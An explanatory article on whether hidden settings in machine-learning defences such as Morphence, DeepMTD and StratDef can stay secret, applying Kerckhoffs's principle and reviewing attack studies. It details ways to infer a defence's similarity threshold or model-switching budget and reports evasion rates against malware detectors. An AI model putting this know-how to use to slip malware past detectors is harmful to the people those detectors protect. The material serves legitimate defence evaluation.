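# Secret settings in machine-learning defences: what leaks, and whether unpredictability can replace secrecy

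## What does Kerckhoffs's principle require of a machine-learning defence?

A secret setting is a number or rule that controls how a machine-learning defence works and that the defender hides from attackers. Some defences replace the model after a certain number of queries, and their operators hide that number. Others switch between several models, and their operators hide which models they use or the order in which they use them. Researchers call both kinds moving target defences. A stateful defence stores the queries it receives and refuses a new query that is too similar to an earlier one, and its operator hides the similarity threshold.

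Defenders hide these things because an attacker who knew them could plan around them. Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, requires a system to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key, so defenders should not need this secrecy. Most of the evidence on whether machine-learning defences meet that standard comes from malware detectors and image classifiers.

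### Evasion attacks, and what the attacker knows

Suppose an email provider runs a malware detector on attachments. The detector is a classifier trained on files labelled malicious or benign. It gives each new file one of those labels, sometimes with a score. An attacker has working malware that the detector catches. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the file but not the detector, for instance by adding harmless data to the file, until the detector labels it benign. The altered file is called an adversarial example.

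The definition of a fair alteration depends on the field. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that altered malware must keep its malicious behaviour, whereas research on images usually requires the change to be small. If D measures the distance between images and ε is the largest change allowed, an altered version x′ of an image x qualifies when D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong.

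The attacker can find the right alteration in two ways. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly alters the file and submits it to the detector, keeping the changes that lower the score. If the detector returns only a label, the attack still works but needs many more queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a separate detector, called a substitute, alters the file against it, and then submits the finished file to the real detector. This often succeeds because models with different training data, and even different architectures, tend to share mistakes. Attackers can also combine the two methods. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes attackers who send the target carefully chosen queries and build the substitute from its answers.

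Security researchers sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can only send inputs and read answers. Threat models (the written assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities) vary in how many queries they allow a black-box attacker and whether the answers include scores. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. Vassilev's presentation on the subject lists a gray-box attacker alongside the other two. The term usually means an attacker with partial knowledge, though usage varies. Someone who has read the paper describing a defence but does not know which numbers the operator chose is a gray-box attacker, the kind a secret setting ought to stop.

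An attacker can move from one of these levels to another. Papernot points out that an insider can leak a black-box model, a customer can reverse-engineer the software on a device that runs it, and a patient attacker can extract a substitute through queries alone. A defence that is safe only against black-box attackers therefore stops being safe once any of these things happens.

### The principle in cryptography and computing

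In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. Nobody disputed that it should suit the telegraph, be portable and be easy to operate. The other three requirements were contentious. The enemy should be unable to break the cipher in practice, even if it could be broken in mathematical theory. The system should not require secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

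Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean secrecy of the tables, codebooks and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. He worried mainly about loss rather than treachery, because an army has to give its codebook to many people, any of whom could lose it in battle. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

Kerckhoffs also rejected the view, held by some officers, that a cipher need only survive three or four hours because battlefield orders soon go out of date and the key can always be changed. He replied that some messages matter for longer than a day, and that an enemy who solves one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. He considered the ability to change keys essential but warned against relying on it amid the accidents of a long campaign. The designer of a moving target defence makes much the same assumption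 as those officers. An adversarial example that works against the current model keeps working until the defender replaces that model, so being able to replace it helps only if the defender does so in time.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, defines the principle in its modern form as the requirement that the security of a cryptosystem lie only in the choice of its keys, with everything else treated as public knowledge. On his website, he adds that the designer must assume the method is public while creating it. This does not oblige anyone to publish it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, also read the principle as a warning against relying on concealment; whether concealment adds anything to a sound design is a separate debate. They take Kerckhoffs to mean that the enemy may know the system's parameters as well as its design. On that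 reading, the designer of a machine-learning defence must assume that the enemy may know a hidden threshold too.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave Kerckhoffs's principle a mathematical form. It defines a cipher as a set of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, together with the probability pᵢ that the sender will pick each one. The key is the index i. To send a message M, the sender picks i and transmits E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows every transformation and every probability, but not the value of i. All the secrecy comes from the enemy's uncertainty about which key the sender picked, so a system with only one possible key has no secrecy.

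Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He replied that assuming they do know it is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because the enemy will eventually find the system out. His second reply is more useful for thinking about settings. A codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used can treat the type as the first part of the key and give each type a probability. An unknown feature of the system therefore does count as secret, but only to the extent that it adds possibilities for the codebreaker to consider. Uncertainty among three types multiplies those possibilities by about three, whereas the key of a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, multiplies them by 26!, or roughly 4 × 10²⁶.

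Even with that enormous number of possible keys, using a key can reveal information about it. Every intercepted letter rules out some keys, and on average the enemy's uncertainty about the key never rises as more text comes in. Shannon estimated the amount of text that leaves one plausible solution as H(K)/D, where H(K) is the logarithm of the number of equally likely keys and D measures the redundancy of the language. For simple substitution in English, this is about 30 letters. That much text contains enough information to determine the solution, but finding it may take a lot of work. Perfect secrecy, in which the intercepted text tells the enemy nothing about the message, is possible, but the sender then has to generate fresh key at least as fast as messages.

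Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the rule into computing in their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under the name "open design", they asked that a protection mechanism depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and never on attackers' ignorance. They argued that openness lets reviewers examine the mechanism without endangering it and lets sceptical users check it for themselves, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the relevant pages of the tutorial in *Principles*, for a course on computer security.

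Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the work factor, which is the effort needed to defeat a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. The number of values a secret could take means little unless we also know how fast an attacker can test them. For example, the 456,976 (26⁴) possible four-letter passwords may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under half a second.

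### How the principle applies to tests of machine-learning defences

By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and others had broken most of them soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues blamed weak testing for much of this. They argued that a proper test should start from Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They considered it unreasonable to suppose that the defence algorithm could stay secret, even under a black-box threat model. They preferred white-box tests because a defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

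They did allow some secrets, much as encryption allows secret keys. The defender has to justify each secret, which should generally meet two conditions. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker who can query the system should not be able to extract any information about the secret.

Carlini and colleagues give one example of a defence that satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle and one that violates it. The first makes a fresh random choice each time it classifies an input. The attacker can't know the choice in advance, which is consistent with the principle as long as the attacker is assumed to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The second picks a single random vector once and adds it to every output of the network. An attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output the network would give without it from the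 observed output. Choosing the vector at random from a huge number of possible values doesn't keep it secret, because every output reveals it.

Randomness needs particular care in testing because it can make a defence look better than it is. The query attacks that existed in 2019 did badly against randomised models, but the guide describes this as a challenge for future work on attacks, not as proof that such models are safe. An evaluator should state what the attacker knows about the randomness and confirm that the attack succeeds when the random choice is fixed at one value, because an attack that fails even then was stopped by something other than randomness.

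All of this serves to test a defence against an adaptive attacker, one who designs the attack around that particular defence. "Adaptive security" here means security against such an attacker. Cryptographers also use the phrase for security against attackers who choose their next move as a protocol runs. A query attack is adaptive in that second sense, because each query depends on earlier answers, but a ready-made query attack that ignores the defence is not adaptive in the sense used here. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in tests against non-adaptive attacks and no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

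### Design, settings, keys and draws

The email provider might hold five detectors and pick one at random for each attachment. Three layers of this defence could be secret. The design is the scheme itself, which is to keep a pool of models and choose among them at random. The settings are the operator's specific choices, such as the five models in the pool, the probability of picking each one, and the number of attachments after which the provider retrains them all. The third layer consists of random values, which can be draws or keys. A draw is the outcome of one random choice, such as the selection of detector 3 for a particular attachment. A key is a secret random value that the defence reuses for a while, as in schemes that transform each input in a way that depends on the key.

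The principle permits secrecy only in that last layer. The reason is easiest to see if we ask how many values a secret could take, whether the defender can easily replace it, and whether using it reveals it. The first question comes from Shannon's count of possible keys and from the work factor. The other two are the conditions that Carlini and colleagues set.

| Secret | How many values? | Cheap to replace? | Does use reveal it? |
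|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Few plausible schemes | No, the defender has to build another defence | Often, and staff and publications may reveal it sooner |
| Setting | Usually few enough to search | Sometimes, but a change affects accuracy, cost or honest users | Usually, because the defence behaves differently at different values |
| Key | As many as the designer likes | Yes, if the designer planned for it | It must not, and the designer has to show this |
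| Draw | Perhaps only a handful | Yes, the next query brings a new one | Perhaps, but by then it is out of date |

A similarity threshold is an example of a setting that fails as a secret. Suppose a stateful defence scores the likeness of two files from 0 to 100 and refuses the second file if the score exceeds some whole number. There are 101 possible thresholds. If an attacker can prepare pairs of files with a chosen likeness, each refusal or acceptance shows whether that pair's score is above the threshold. By halving the remaining range each time, the attacker can find the exact value in at most seven tests. The operator can then change the threshold, but lowering it makes the defence begin to refuse honest customers who resubmit a corrected file, and raising it lets more of an attack through. Fewer than 101 values therefore work tolerably well, and the attacker can work out roughly which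 they are.

A defender could call the threshold a key, and Shannon's treatment of unknown systems allows this, but it would be a very poor key. A secret counts as a key rather than a setting if it does well on the three questions, and a designer can sometimes move a value from one category to the other. If the provider randomly picks a new number of attachments before each retraining, that number becomes a draw. The range it is drawn from is then the setting, and the designer should assume that the attacker knows it.

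A random draw from a small set is easy to guess. If a defence picks one of five equally likely detectors for each query, an attacker can guess the choice correctly one time in five. But each draw applies to only one query, so a correct guess doesn't help the attacker predict the next draw. This protection disappears if the provider rotates the detectors in a fixed order, because an attacker who knows the order and the current position can predict every later choice.

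Trained weights are hard to classify as either public design or secret key. A defender can replace them, but only by retraining the model, and an attacker can approximate them with a substitute model. White-box tests avoid the question by giving the attacker both the weights and the design.

### Three quantities that share the name "query budget"

Discussions of these defences use "query budget" for three different numbers, and any claim about what an attacker gains from knowing "the budget" is meaningless if the writer confuses them.

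The switching budget, Q, is the number of queries after which the defence replaces its models. The defender chooses it, like any other setting. The attack cost, c, is the number of queries an attack needs against one unchanged configuration. Nobody sets it directly, because it depends on the attack and the model, and the usual way to measure it is to run the attack and count the queries. It is the closest equivalent here to Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor. A usage limit caps the number of queries one account may send, and a customer who reaches it learns its value. Carlini and colleagues mention a limited number of queries as one possible restriction on a black-box attacker. This restricts the attacker's access, so it is closer to a usage limit than to a switching budget.

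Suppose, for illustration, that Q is 1,000, c is 600, the usage limit is 100, and only the attacker sends queries. The usage limit forces the attacker to open six accounts, but the attack still takes 600 queries. If the attack begins just after the defence replaces its models, it finishes 400 queries before the next replacement. If it begins 500 queries later, it still needs 100 more queries when the defence next replaces its models.

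## Which settings do moving target defences rely on?

Besides the switching budget, the operator of a moving target defence chooses how many models to make, how much they should differ, and how the defence picks the one that answers. These choices constrain one another, so an attacker who learns one can often narrow down the others. Morphence, a defence for image classifiers, is a clear example because its paper lists the settings used and gives reasons for most of them.

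### How Morphence makes and uses its models

Amich and Eshete (2021) designed *Morphence* so that attackers would have no fixed model to probe and then fool repeatedly. It answers from a pool of n models, called students, and discards the whole pool after Q queries.

Every student starts as a copy of one accurate base model. The defender adds random noise to the copy's weights, and a setting called λ controls how large the noise tends to be. More noise makes the students differ more, so an adversarial example that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. But too much noise ruins a student's accuracy, so the defender retrains each student on its own altered version of the training images, for example with every image slightly rotated, and then checks its accuracy. If the student is still less accurate than the base model by more than a permitted margin, the defender starts again with a smaller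 λ.

Next, the defender trains p of the n students on adversarial examples as well. This adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images, so the other n − p students are trained without it. All n students classify each query, and Morphence returns the most confident student's answer. Amich and Eshete expected the adversarially trained students to be more confident about adversarial images and the others to be more confident about ordinary ones.

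They tested the defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each pool held ten students, of which they hardened five for MNIST and eight or nine for CIFAR10. They set Q to 1,000 because they had 5,000 test images and five pools prepared in advance, so this value is a poor guide to what a live service would use.

Morphence uses randomness only to make the students. Once a pool is in place, it finds the most confident student by a fixed calculation, so the same image gets the same answer until the defence replaces the pool. Amich and Eshete suggest that the random weights prevent attackers from getting consistent answers to repeated queries, but under their selection rule this holds only when the pool is replaced between queries.

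Amich and Eshete point out that someone who knew every detail of their method would still find it hard to reproduce the exact pool, so the random weights do have one property of a key. But an attacker doesn't need the exact pool if adversarial examples carry over from one pool to the next. In Amich and Eshete's test, about 13% of the examples that fooled one MNIST pool also fooled later pools, compared with about 79% for CIFAR10.

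### What the pool size gives away, and whose queries count

Amich and Eshete admit that n is sensitive. They write that an attacker who guesses it correctly can work out which student model is answering each query by looking for patterns in the answers to many inputs. The defence then becomes "a sitting target", because it can only move among n models. They did not test this attack, but they give it as their reason for replacing the pool, since a new pool makes what the attacker has learned out of date. The protection therefore depends on Q, which determines how long that knowledge stays useful.

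They never say outright whether Q counts one user's queries or everyone's, but the design makes sense only if it counts everyone's. They rejected the idea of refusing to answer suspicious users, because such users are hard to identify from their queries and the defence would turn away honest users. Replacing the pool doesn't require identifying anybody. They also calculate how quickly the defence uses up its spare pools from the total number of queries it answers, with no term for the number of users.

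This means an attacker cannot tell when the next replacement is due by counting only their own queries. Suppose again that Q is 1,000 and an attack needs 600 queries, but that honest customers now send half the traffic. Even an attacker who starts just after a replacement can send only about 500 queries before the next one.

### Why the switching budget cannot be very small

A smaller Q gives attackers less time, so a defender might like to replace the pool every ten queries. The obstacle is that training a new pool takes time. Morphence keeps a stock of finished pools in reserve, and Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, repeat the condition from the original design that stops the stock from running out:

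K_t · Qmax · T_q > T_n, with K_t > 0

Here K_t is the number of pools in reserve at time t, Qmax is the switching budget (Q), T_q is the time the defence takes to answer one query, and T_n is the time it takes to make a new pool of n students. The left-hand side is how long the reserve will last if queries arrive back to back, which must be longer than T_n. The smallest workable budget is therefore about T_n / (K_t · T_q).

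Suppose a new pool takes an hour (3,600 seconds) to make, each answer takes a tenth of a second, and there are five pools in reserve. With Q at 1,000, each pool lasts 100 seconds and the reserve runs out after 500 seconds, long before the new pool is ready. Q has to exceed 3,600 / (5 × 0.1) = 7,200 to satisfy the condition.

Even that value works only for the first hour. By the time the new pool is ready, the defence has nearly used up the original five. K_t is now 1, and the same condition requires a Q of more than 36,000. A reserve can cover a busy period. But if the defence is always busy and makes one pool at a time, each pool has to last as long as the next one takes to make. Amich and colleagues accept that Qmax has to vary with the state of the reserve.

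The condition also ties Q to n. A larger pool gives the defence more models to move among but takes longer to make, so Q must rise and each pool is exposed for longer. The designers recommend no particular n because of this trade-off and because the choice depends on the defender's computing power.

An outside attacker can use the same formula, estimating T_q by timing the answers and T_n, roughly, by training a similar pool. The attacker still doesn't know how many pools are in reserve or how fast the defender's hardware is, so they can only work out a plausible range for Q, though a much narrower one than "any whole number".

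An attacker might also interfere with the replacements. *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* (Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews, 2026) reviews defences for networked devices such as sensors and appliances. It points out that a flood of queries could use up pools of models faster than the defence can make them. If the defence keeps the old pool until a new one is ready, the attacker has stopped the target from moving. The review recommends replacing models one at a time and finding faster ways to make them. It raises this as a risk in the design and reports no experiment that demonstrates it.

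### The extra threshold in Morphence-2.0

The original rule for choosing a student did not always work as intended. Amich and colleagues found that it had sent almost all the CIFAR10 examples from one standard attack, PGD, to students without adversarial training. Morphence-2.0 therefore measures how far each input lies from the training data. If the distance reaches a threshold τ, only the adversarially trained students compete to answer; otherwise, only the other students do.

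The defender sets τ from the distances of ordinary images. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of ordinary images go to the hardened students. When Amich and colleagues lowered τ to the 90th percentile on CIFAR10, accuracy under the PGD attack rose from 28% to 52%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83% to 79%. A defender who cares about ordinary users cannot lower τ much further, so an attacker has few sensible values to consider. Knowing τ would help the attacker, because any adversarial example that stays below it goes only to the unhardened students.

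The tests of both versions include attacks that the designers call white-box, in which the attacker has full access to the base model but not to the students that answer the queries. The other attacks query the defence. None of them is designed to keep an input below τ or to time its queries around Q.

### DeepMTD, MTDeep and StratDef

DeepMTD protects the cameras of cars and similar machines. It began as fMTD, which Song, Yan and Tan (2019) presented in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*. Each car receives the same factory model, adds random noise to copies of it, and retrains the copies to produce N models of its own. All N models classify each image, and the system takes the most common label. If the share of models that agree is no higher than a threshold T, the system treats the image as adversarial and can ask the driver to judge it.

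An attacker would like to know N, T and the strength of the noise, but there is no query count to discover. The car makes its models when it receives the factory model, and can make more whenever its computer is idle, such as while the car charges overnight. Song and colleagues' embedded computer took about 45 minutes to make 20 models for road signs.

"Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples" follows Kerckhoffs's principle more explicitly than Morphence does. It assumes that the attacker has the factory model and the training data, and can know the method and the probability distributions from which the random numbers are drawn. Only the random numbers are secret. The paper calls the resulting models "quasi-secret", because anyone who has the factory model knows a good deal about the models derived from it. According to Ryan and colleagues, the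 later DeepMTD paper also considers attackers who train against several models at once.

MTDeep, which Sengupta and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps a small, fixed set of neural networks with different architectures and picks one at random for each image. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of networks as three. The important settings are the networks themselves and the probability of choosing each. The defender calculates those probabilities with a Stackelberg game, a mathematical model in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Song and colleagues regard this as a weak kind of moving target because the attacker knows all the candidate networks, just not which one is in use. With so few networks, they argue, an attacker might well find one example that fools them all.

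*StratDef* (2022) applies a similar approach to malware detection. It offers the operator several methods for selecting models and setting the probability of using each one, depending on how strong and intense an attack the operator expects. Ryan and colleagues found that some configurations for strong, intense attacks use only two models and choose one of them with probability 0.985507, so the other answers about one query in 69. An attacker who learned this could target only the more likely model and be right almost every time.

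### Static, hybrid and dynamic defences

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, sort defences by how they respond to repeated queries with the same input. A static defence always gives the same answer. A hybrid defence gives the same answer until a condition is met, such as reaching a query budget, after which the answer may change. A dynamic defence may change its answer from one query to the next. They class ordinary ensembles, such as a fixed group of models that vote, as static, and moving target defences as either hybrid or dynamic.

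By these definitions, Morphence is hybrid, and MTDeep and StratDef are dynamic. DeepMTD's models vote, so the same image gets the same answer until the car makes new models. DeepMTD is therefore hybrid if the car keeps making new models and static if it makes only one set. Ryan and colleagues observe that it is unclear how often, if ever, Rashid and Such renewed DeepMTD's models when they tested it. The poor results from that test may therefore be for the static version.

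Which setting is useful to an attacker depends on the class of defence. Against a hybrid defence, it is the one that determines when the next change happens, which for Morphence is Q. Against a dynamic defence, waiting for the next change achieves nothing, so the useful settings are the set of models and their probabilities.

Ryan and colleagues instead distinguish defences that rotate a fixed set of models ("naive") from those that build new models while running ("full"). They consider only full defences strong enough for networked devices, because a patient attacker can eventually study every model in a fixed set. MTDeep and StratDef, which are dynamic, therefore count as naive, while Morphence, which is hybrid, counts as full. Ryan and colleagues found only four full designs among 122 papers of interest.

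One of these, Sardino, is a later design from the DeepMTD team. It makes a new group of models for every camera frame, using a separate network to generate their weights from random numbers. This takes milliseconds instead of 45 minutes, which removes the main reason for a large switching budget. However, Sardino uses the new models without checking them first. Checking 100 of them took 7.2 seconds in the team's experiments, which is too long for a moving car.

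MTDroid, an Android malware detector, renews its models after a series of queries or after too many failures. Ryan and colleagues question how MTDroid could count its failures in practice, since it doesn't detect the evasion attacks that succeed.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

For HybridMTD, Tahayori and colleagues trained ten models each for images, text, network records and heart signals. For each input, the defence picks four of the ten relevant models at random and returns their most common answer, breaking ties at random. The researchers present the 210 possible groups of four as a source of unpredictability.

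The attacker doesn't have to guess which of the 210 possible groups of four models is in use, so the attack is easier than that number suggests. Suppose there are only two labels, and an adversarial example fools exactly four of the ten models. Then 25 groups contain at least three fooled models, which gives the wrong answer a majority. Another 90 contain two, which produces a tie that the attacker wins half the time. The example succeeds in (25 + 45) / 210 of attempts, or one in three. An example that fools seven models succeeds about 82% of the time, and one that fools nine always succeeds.

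Tahayori and colleagues tested a white-box attacker who knows the settings, including all ten models and the fact that four of them vote. But the attacker builds each example to fool only four models, so much of that knowledge goes unused. They call attacks on more of the models unrealistic and leave them to future work, although their attacker already has everything such an attack requires. Their results on Twitter posts suggest how effective such an attack might be. Examples built to fool four models often fooled most of the others too, and accuracy under one white-box attack fell from 66% to 22%, compared with 20% for a single undefended model.

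A second recent design changes how Morphence selects a student. *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Scheduler for Morphence*, a master's project (Annem, 2026), uses a Stackelberg game to set the probability of choosing each student, and applies the scheme to vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. Amich and Eshete considered random selection for the original Morphence and rejected it in favour of the most confident student, although Annem describes the original as switching among students at random. The change is therefore bigger than Annem's description suggests, because it makes a hybrid defence dynamic and adds a new setting, the probabilities. Annem's summary of the experiments mentions white-box attacks but no attacker who knows those probabilities.

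The review by Ryan and colleagues offers a different picture of the attacker, as someone who can buy a device, take it apart and study the detector inside at leisure. Hiding the settings would do little to stop such a person. Ryan and colleagues want each device to run different models, so that studying one device reveals less about the others. Their review does not propose a finished defence or include attack tests of its own.

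The table gives the main settings of each design alongside the knowledge that its designers allowed the attacker.

| Defence and class | Main settings | What triggers a change | What the designers assumed the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphence (hybrid) | n, p, λ, Q | Q queries since the last replacement | The base model, or only the defence's answers |
| Morphence-2.0 (hybrid) | The same, plus the threshold τ | Q queries since the last replacement | The base model, or only the defence's answers |
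| DeepMTD (hybrid if renewed, otherwise static) | N, noise strength, agreement threshold T | A new factory model or idle computing time | The factory model, training data, method and probability distributions, but not the random numbers |
| MTDeep (dynamic) | The networks and their probabilities | Every query | The candidate networks, but not which one is answering |
| StratDef (dynamic) | The models and their probabilities | Every query | Depends on the attack scenario the operator plans for |
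| HybridMTD (dynamic) | Ten models, four voting | Every query | White-box: all ten models and the number voting. Black-box: the types of model and the number voting |
| Stackelberg scheduler for Morphence (dynamic) | The students and their probabilities | Every query | White-box access to models; knowledge of the probabilities not specified |

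## Can an attacker discover the switching budget, and what does it gain?

Morphence's operator doesn't announce Q, but anyone who can send queries can watch for when the answers change. Rashid and Such tried this on their own copy of Morphence, in a study they describe as the first to compare moving target defences under different kinds of attack. They released a preprint in 2023, and the version Ryan and colleagues cite appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2025.

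### The defences, the malware and the attackers

Rashid and Such built malware detectors around four moving defences: DeepMTD with 20 models, Morphence with four students and Q set to 1,000, MTDeep with five neural networks, and StratDef configured for a strong attacker. They added three static defences: a group of models that decides by majority vote, a group that uses "veto voting" and classifies a file as malicious if any model does, and a single network with adversarial training.

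They tried to keep each defence close to its original paper, but used four students for Morphence instead of the original ten. Ryan and colleagues object that the study relied on those original designs and so missed much better ones, such as Sardino, and that it left out MTDroid.

The malware came from three collections, DREBIN and AndroZoo for Android and SLEIPNIR for Windows. The detectors represent each program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a particular function or contacts a particular network address. The lists range from 10,000 features for AndroZoo to almost 59,000 for DREBIN. On Android the attacker may add some features and remove others, but on Windows the attacker may only add features, which makes evasion harder.

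These rules are meant to keep the malware working, but Rashid and Such describe their checks as a lower bound on preserving what it does. They altered the lists, not the programs themselves, so an "evasion" in their results is a list that fooled the detector. They attacked with 229 malware samples from DREBIN, 230 from SLEIPNIR and 234 from AndroZoo.

They modelled two attackers. Both receive only a label for each query, and neither knows that the target moves, let alone how often. The black-box attacker knows roughly what kind of features the detector uses, and the gray-box attacker also has the detector's training data. Unlike someone who has read the paper describing a defence, the gray-box attacker has leaked data but knows nothing about the design.

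Both attackers use the same basic query attack. They take a malware sample, give it a feature from benign programs, submit it, and repeat until the label changes to benign or they reach a cap on queries. The black-box attacker chooses features at random and, on Android, may also remove some. The gray-box attacker adds them in order of how common they are in benign programs. Rashid and Such tested caps of up to 500 queries.

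For the transfer attack, each attacker trains four substitutes: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. In the most successful version, the attacker submits an altered sample only if it fools at least three of the four. The black-box attacker trains the substitutes on the target's responses to up to about 1,500 queries. The gray-box attacker trains them on the leaked data and sends no queries beforehand.

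### Looking for changes in the answers

Rashid and Such first checked whether each defence really moved by sending a range of inputs 100 times each and looking for changes in the labels. The labels from DeepMTD and MTDeep hardly changed. Rashid and Such suspected that DeepMTD was not renewing its models effectively. MTDeep's game had assigned all the probability to one of its five networks, so an attacker faced a single model. StratDef's labels varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR.

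Morphence gives the same answer to the same input until it replaces its pool, so it will usually look like a static defence to an attacker who repeats an input 100 times. Rashid and Such needed a longer run to find Q. They chose a time when the system was not busy, then sent one input up to 10,000 times. An outsider can recognise such a time because Morphence puts queries in a queue and answers more slowly when it is busy.

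The label changed after roughly 3,000 queries, reverted at 5,000, changed again at 7,000 and reverted at 8,000. Rashid and Such concluded that the pool changed about every 1,000 queries, or that Q was at most 1,000. The upper bound was correct, but they already knew the answer because they had set Q to 1,000 themselves.

### How good is the estimate?

The upper bound is valid if Q is fixed and nobody else is sending queries. The label can change only when Morphence replaces the pool, so the number of queries between two changes must be a whole multiple of Q. The shortest gap in the run was about 1,000 queries, between the changes at 7,000 and 8,000, so Q can't be larger than that.

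Q could be smaller than 1,000, since 500 and 250 also divide all the gaps, but a smaller Q would probably have produced some changes in between. With Q at 500, the defence would replace its pool 19 times during the run. If four of those replacements, chosen at random, changed the label, they would all be a multiple of 1,000 queries apart only about 9% of the time. This is evidence for 1,000 over 500, but it doesn't rule out 500. An attacker could make this comparison from an exact log of the queries, but Rashid and Such give the positions of the changes only to the nearest thousand.

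An attacker can see a replacement only if the new pool labels the probe, the input being tested, differently from the old one. With Q at 1,000, the run included nine replacements, and the label changed at only four of them. An attacker who had stopped after 2,500 queries would have seen no change. Rashid and Such acknowledge that a constant label may mean the probe was unsuitable or the run too short.

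Their probe was close to the best possible for a single probe. Suppose each new pool independently labels the probe malicious with probability p. Two consecutive pools then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The probe's label changed at four of nine replacements, which is near that limit. Rashid and Such don't explain how they chose the input, and most inputs would probably do worse, because detectors trained on similar data agree about the great majority of programs. If a probe's label changes at only one replacement in ten, the chance of seeing no change in nine replacements is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

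An attacker can get around this by using many probes. If each probe changes label with probability d, and the probes behave independently, the chance that all m of them miss a replacement is

(1 − d)^m

With d = 0.1 and m = 30, the attacker misses about 4% of replacements. Catching 99% of them would take 44 probes. The attacker sends the 30 probes in rotation, repeating each one every 30 queries, so a changed label usually locates the replacement to within a few dozen queries.

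The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the probes are independent. Thirty slightly different versions of one program may all change label together or all stay the same, and then the attacker learns little more from them than from a single probe. The attacker does better with varied programs that lie close to the boundary between malicious and benign. A query attack produces such inputs as a by-product, since the last version the detector caught differs by only one feature from the first version it missed.

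An attacker who misses replacements will always overestimate Q. If they see only every second replacement, they will estimate Q at 2,000 when it is 1,000, and an attack planned to take 1,500 queries will fail. More probing can lower the estimate but never raise it, as long as the schedule is fixed and the attacker is the only user.

Other users' queries also use up the budget, which makes it harder to estimate. An attacker who sends half the traffic would estimate Q at about 500, which is the right number for planning an attack as long as the attacker's share of the traffic stays the same. If honest customers send 80% of the queries at busy times, the attacker gets only about 200 between replacements. When the share varies like this, the gaps are no longer multiples of a single number. For example, if one pool can last for between 400 and 600 of the attacker's queries, a gap of 1,200 could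 be two pools of 600 or three of 400.

Rashid and Such ran this experiment once, on a quiet test copy, and warn that the number of queries needed may differ in practice. They suggest confirming the result with another input but do not report doing so. The experiment shows that an operator cannot count on hiding a fixed Q from someone who can send 10,000 queries undisturbed. How accurately an attacker could measure Q on a busy commercial service is still unknown.

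Sending the 10,000 queries would also require 100 accounts if each account were limited to 100 queries, and a stateful defence would detect the same input arriving thousands of times. Whether the result is worth the effort depends on how many queries the attack itself takes.

### Most attacks already fitted inside the budget

Most attacks in the study took far fewer than 1,000 queries. The table gives the results of the query attacks. The averages cover all seven defences, including the three that don't move.

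| Query attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box: average evasion rate | 72% | 90.3% | 69% |
| Black-box: highest evasion rate | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Black-box: average queries to evade most defences | Under 100 | Under 100 | Under 150 |
| Gray-box: average evasion rate | 84.6% | 79.6% | 91% |
| Gray-box: highest evasion rate | 99% | 100% | 94% |
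| Gray-box: average queries to evade | Under 80 for most defences | Fewer than black-box | 44% fewer than black-box |

Rashid and Such define the evasion rate as the number of adversarial examples that fool the target divided by the number that fool the substitutes. Query attacks have no substitutes, so in this table the rate probably means the share of malware samples that the attack got past the detector.

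They put the gray-box attack's advantage at about 20%. That roughly matches the Windows results, but on AndroZoo the gray-box average is almost 11 points lower. They averaged the gray-box figures over all the query caps, including the small ones, which may explain some of the difference.

The defences included in these averages performed very differently. On DREBIN, the black-box attack evaded StratDef and veto voting only about 20% of the time. Morphence did slightly better than the other moving defences against query attacks, mainly when the cap on queries was low. It also raised more false alarms than most of the other defences, which is a serious drawback in a malware detector.

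The low average query counts probably leave out the hardest samples, because an attack that never succeeds has no "queries to evade". But Rashid and Such capped every query attack at 500 queries, so each successful one used at most half of Morphence's budget Q, even though the attackers didn't know the budget existed. A typical successful attack used a tenth to a seventh of it.

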